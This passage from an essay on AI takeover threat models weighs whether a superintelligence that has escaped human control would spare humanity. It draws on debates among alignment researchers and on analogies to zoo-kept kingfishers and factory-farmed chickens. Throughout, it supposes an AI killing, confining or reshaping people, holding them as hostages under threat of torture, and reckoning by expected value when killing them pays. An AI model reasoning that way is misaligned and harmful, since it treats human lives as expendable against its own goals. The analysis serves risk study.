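Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that sparing people would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. Greenblatt agrees that if an AI doesn't care about people at all, and nobody else gives it a reason to keep them, everyone dies. They disagree mainly about whether an AI that had escaped human control would care slightly about people.

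AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI would quite possibly spare humanity. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. He argues that humans give some weight to the wishes of weaker beings that already exist, and that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on such wishes, that might be enough to keep humans alive. Soares thinks any traces of human values in an AI would probably lead it to want something that only resembled living people.

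Part of the apparent disagreement about cost is over what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. One of Greenblatt's commenters pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe is still at least one galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches unless they want variety; they won't spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer people to live, other things being equal, but prefer the extra galaxy much more. Greenblatt answered that he meant a stronger kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources however much that is. He gave the example of people who wouldn't kill a planet of aliens just to gain a galaxy.

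The peach example describes an AI that only adds up value, which is the kind Yudkowsky expects. Many people are more like Greenblatt's example, but they aren't indifferent, since they think it is wrong to kill others to take their things.

Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that an AI itself cares enough to devote a ten-billionth of its resources to people at about 35 percent. If the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome, he thought it about 75 percent likely that trade with distant civilisations or aliens would give it a reason to devote that much. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from roughly 25 percent to 35 percent. Another commenter's estimates were only about 1 percent for the AI's own preferences, 1 percent for trade with humans in other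 worlds and 5 to 10 percent for aliens.

If an AI is indifferent to humans, Greenblatt's 35 percent figure is irrelevant and only the chance of trade matters. The two estimates of that chance, 75 percent and roughly 10 percent, are far apart, and both depend on what aliens and distant civilisations would want, which nobody can observe. Even if sparing people took fewer resources than everyone supposes, that would not settle whether an indifferent AI would do it.

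### What an AI would have to keep

An AI with a purely instrumental reason to keep people would choose whatever arrangement served its purpose with the fewest resources, and that might not involve keeping the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing food with sunlight would take considerably more. Greenblatt thinks uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

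An AI that needed living people might not need many. Conservation biologists call the smallest population likely to last a long time the minimum viable population. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a minimum of 50 breeding animals to avoid the immediate harm of inbreeding, and 500 to preserve enough genetic variety for the species to adapt. David Reed and colleagues (2003) modelled 102 vertebrate species and found that a population needed about 7,000 adults, on average, for a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations. Other biologists doubt that any single number suits every species.

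Most estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself come from people planning voyages to other stars. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 travellers, enough to survive a serious disaster on the way. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that 98 people could be enough, if strict rules prevented close relatives from having children together.

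Even 44,000 people are about one in 180,000 of those alive today. An AI that could prevent disasters and choose who had children with whom would probably need fewer, and frozen embryos would reduce the number further. A reason to keep the human species would therefore give an AI almost no reason to keep any particular person.

Zoos already keep some species this way. After the Second World War, brown tree snakes reached Guam and ate nearly all its forest birds. In the 1980s biologists caught the last 29 Guam kingfishers, and for decades the whole species lived in captivity. There were usually no more than about 150 birds, because zoos had limited space for breeding pairs. Keepers feed the birds, treat their illnesses and decide which ones mate. In 2024 conservationists released nine birds on Palmyra Atoll, a remote, snake-free Pacific island.

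People kept in the same way might be healthy and even comfortable, but few in number. The zoos kept the kingfishers so they could one day return them to the wild, but an indifferent AI would release people only if that served its purpose better than keeping them.

### Chickens

An instrumental reason can also preserve an enormous population in bad conditions. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time because people want their meat and eggs. That is far more than any wild bird, and it makes chickens among the most successful animals on Earth by the earlier test.

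A wild red junglefowl, the chicken's ancestor, can live several years, but farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a breed from 1957 and a commercial breed from 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the newer birds weighed more than four times as much. Fast growth is hard on their legs. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 birds on British farms at an average age of 40 days and found that more than a quarter walked badly and about 3 percent could hardly walk.

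The parents of meat chickens have the same appetite as their offspring, but would grow too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted. For much of their growth, farmers therefore keep them hungry by feeding them less than half of what they would eat. Male chicks from egg-laying breeds don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill billions of them each year, usually on the day they hatch.

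Thompson argued that a patient owner would avoid cruelty that reduced output. Chicken farmers do this by heating the sheds, vaccinating the birds and trying to keep out disease. But a breed that grows four times as large can be more profitable even if many of the birds are lame, and one lame bird among thousands is worth very little. Self-interest leads farmers to prevent suffering that lowers profits, but also to cause suffering when doing so is more profitable.

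Some of the worst practices have ended because people objected to them. The European Union banned barren battery cages from 2012, mainly because voters disliked how hens lived in them. An AI indifferent to people would have no such objections of its own.

The comparison has limits, because an AI probably wouldn't want people for meat. It might want them as workers, as subjects for study or as evidence of its good behaviour. People might be useful as workers or as evidence only if they were fairly content. But an AI could change people to suit its purpose, as breeders changed chickens, and they might then be useful in conditions that nobody alive today would accept.

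### Survival in bad conditions

Some people worry that arguing for human survival could make things worse. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Wei Dai asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to protecting weak beings shouldn't also give a trillionth to other human-like desires, such as enjoying power over people or watching its enemies suffer. He said that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer that the AI killed everyone. He objected to discussions of AIs keeping people alive that barely mentioned s-risks (outcomes worse than death).

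Wei Dai's argument is about an AI that has absorbed some human desires. An indifferent AI would have no wish to hurt anyone, but it might still do so if hurting people was useful. Greenblatt mentions the possibility of threats. If aliens or distant humans would offer an AI something to keep people safe, another AI might expect them to offer even more to stop it from torturing people. The reasons most likely to protect large numbers of humans depend on somebody else caring about them, and that concern also makes people valuable as hostages. A firm policy of never giving in to threats would remove most of the incentive to make them, but an AI might not know which agents had such a policy.

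Other commenters considered a milder outcome, in which people live as the AI's pets. One argued in the thread below *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that being a happy pet is better than being dead. He said that many people already depend on others for everything and their lives still have value. Another replied that people's choices would no longer affect the course of civilisation, or even of their own lives.

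Being a pet is better than being a meat chicken, and most people would probably rather be pets than die. But an indifferent AI would treat people that well only while their happiness was useful to it.

### How long the reasons would last

An AI gives up less by sparing people as it grows. They pose less danger once it is much stronger than they are, and they no longer delay its expansion once its probes have left for other galaxies. The main thing it still gives up is the Earth's sunlight. An AI that values only the number of paperclips could make just as many with that sunlight whether it owned one star or a hundred billion, so owning more stars wouldn't by itself make it more willing to give the sunlight up.

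Several reasons for keeping people would weaken over the same period. The AI would learn whether people had undiscovered uses, robots would replace human workers, and the AI's suspicion that it was in a simulation would probably fade. Even if one of these reasons were strong enough to justify keeping people at first, it might later become too weak to justify leaving them even a little sunlight.

An AI might remain cautious about powerful strangers for much longer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI could take millions of years to be sure it had no equals within reach, and that the matter in human bodies would become less important to it in the meantime.

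This reason can become stronger as the AI grows, because it then has more to lose. Suppose it sees a one in a million chance that killing people would one day make it lose a billionth of everything it owned. When it owns one star, the expected loss is 10<sup>−15</sup> of a star, much less than the sunlight that reaches Earth is worth. When it owns a hundred billion stars, the expected loss is a ten-thousandth of a star, more than 200,000 times what that sunlight is worth.

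But an AI that planned far ahead would compare this risk with the loss from delay from the beginning. The risk amounts to 10<sup>−15</sup> of everything it would eventually own, while a year's delay would lose it about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of it. So the caution that would lead it to spare people once it had spread to other galaxies would be much too weak to keep them alive until then.
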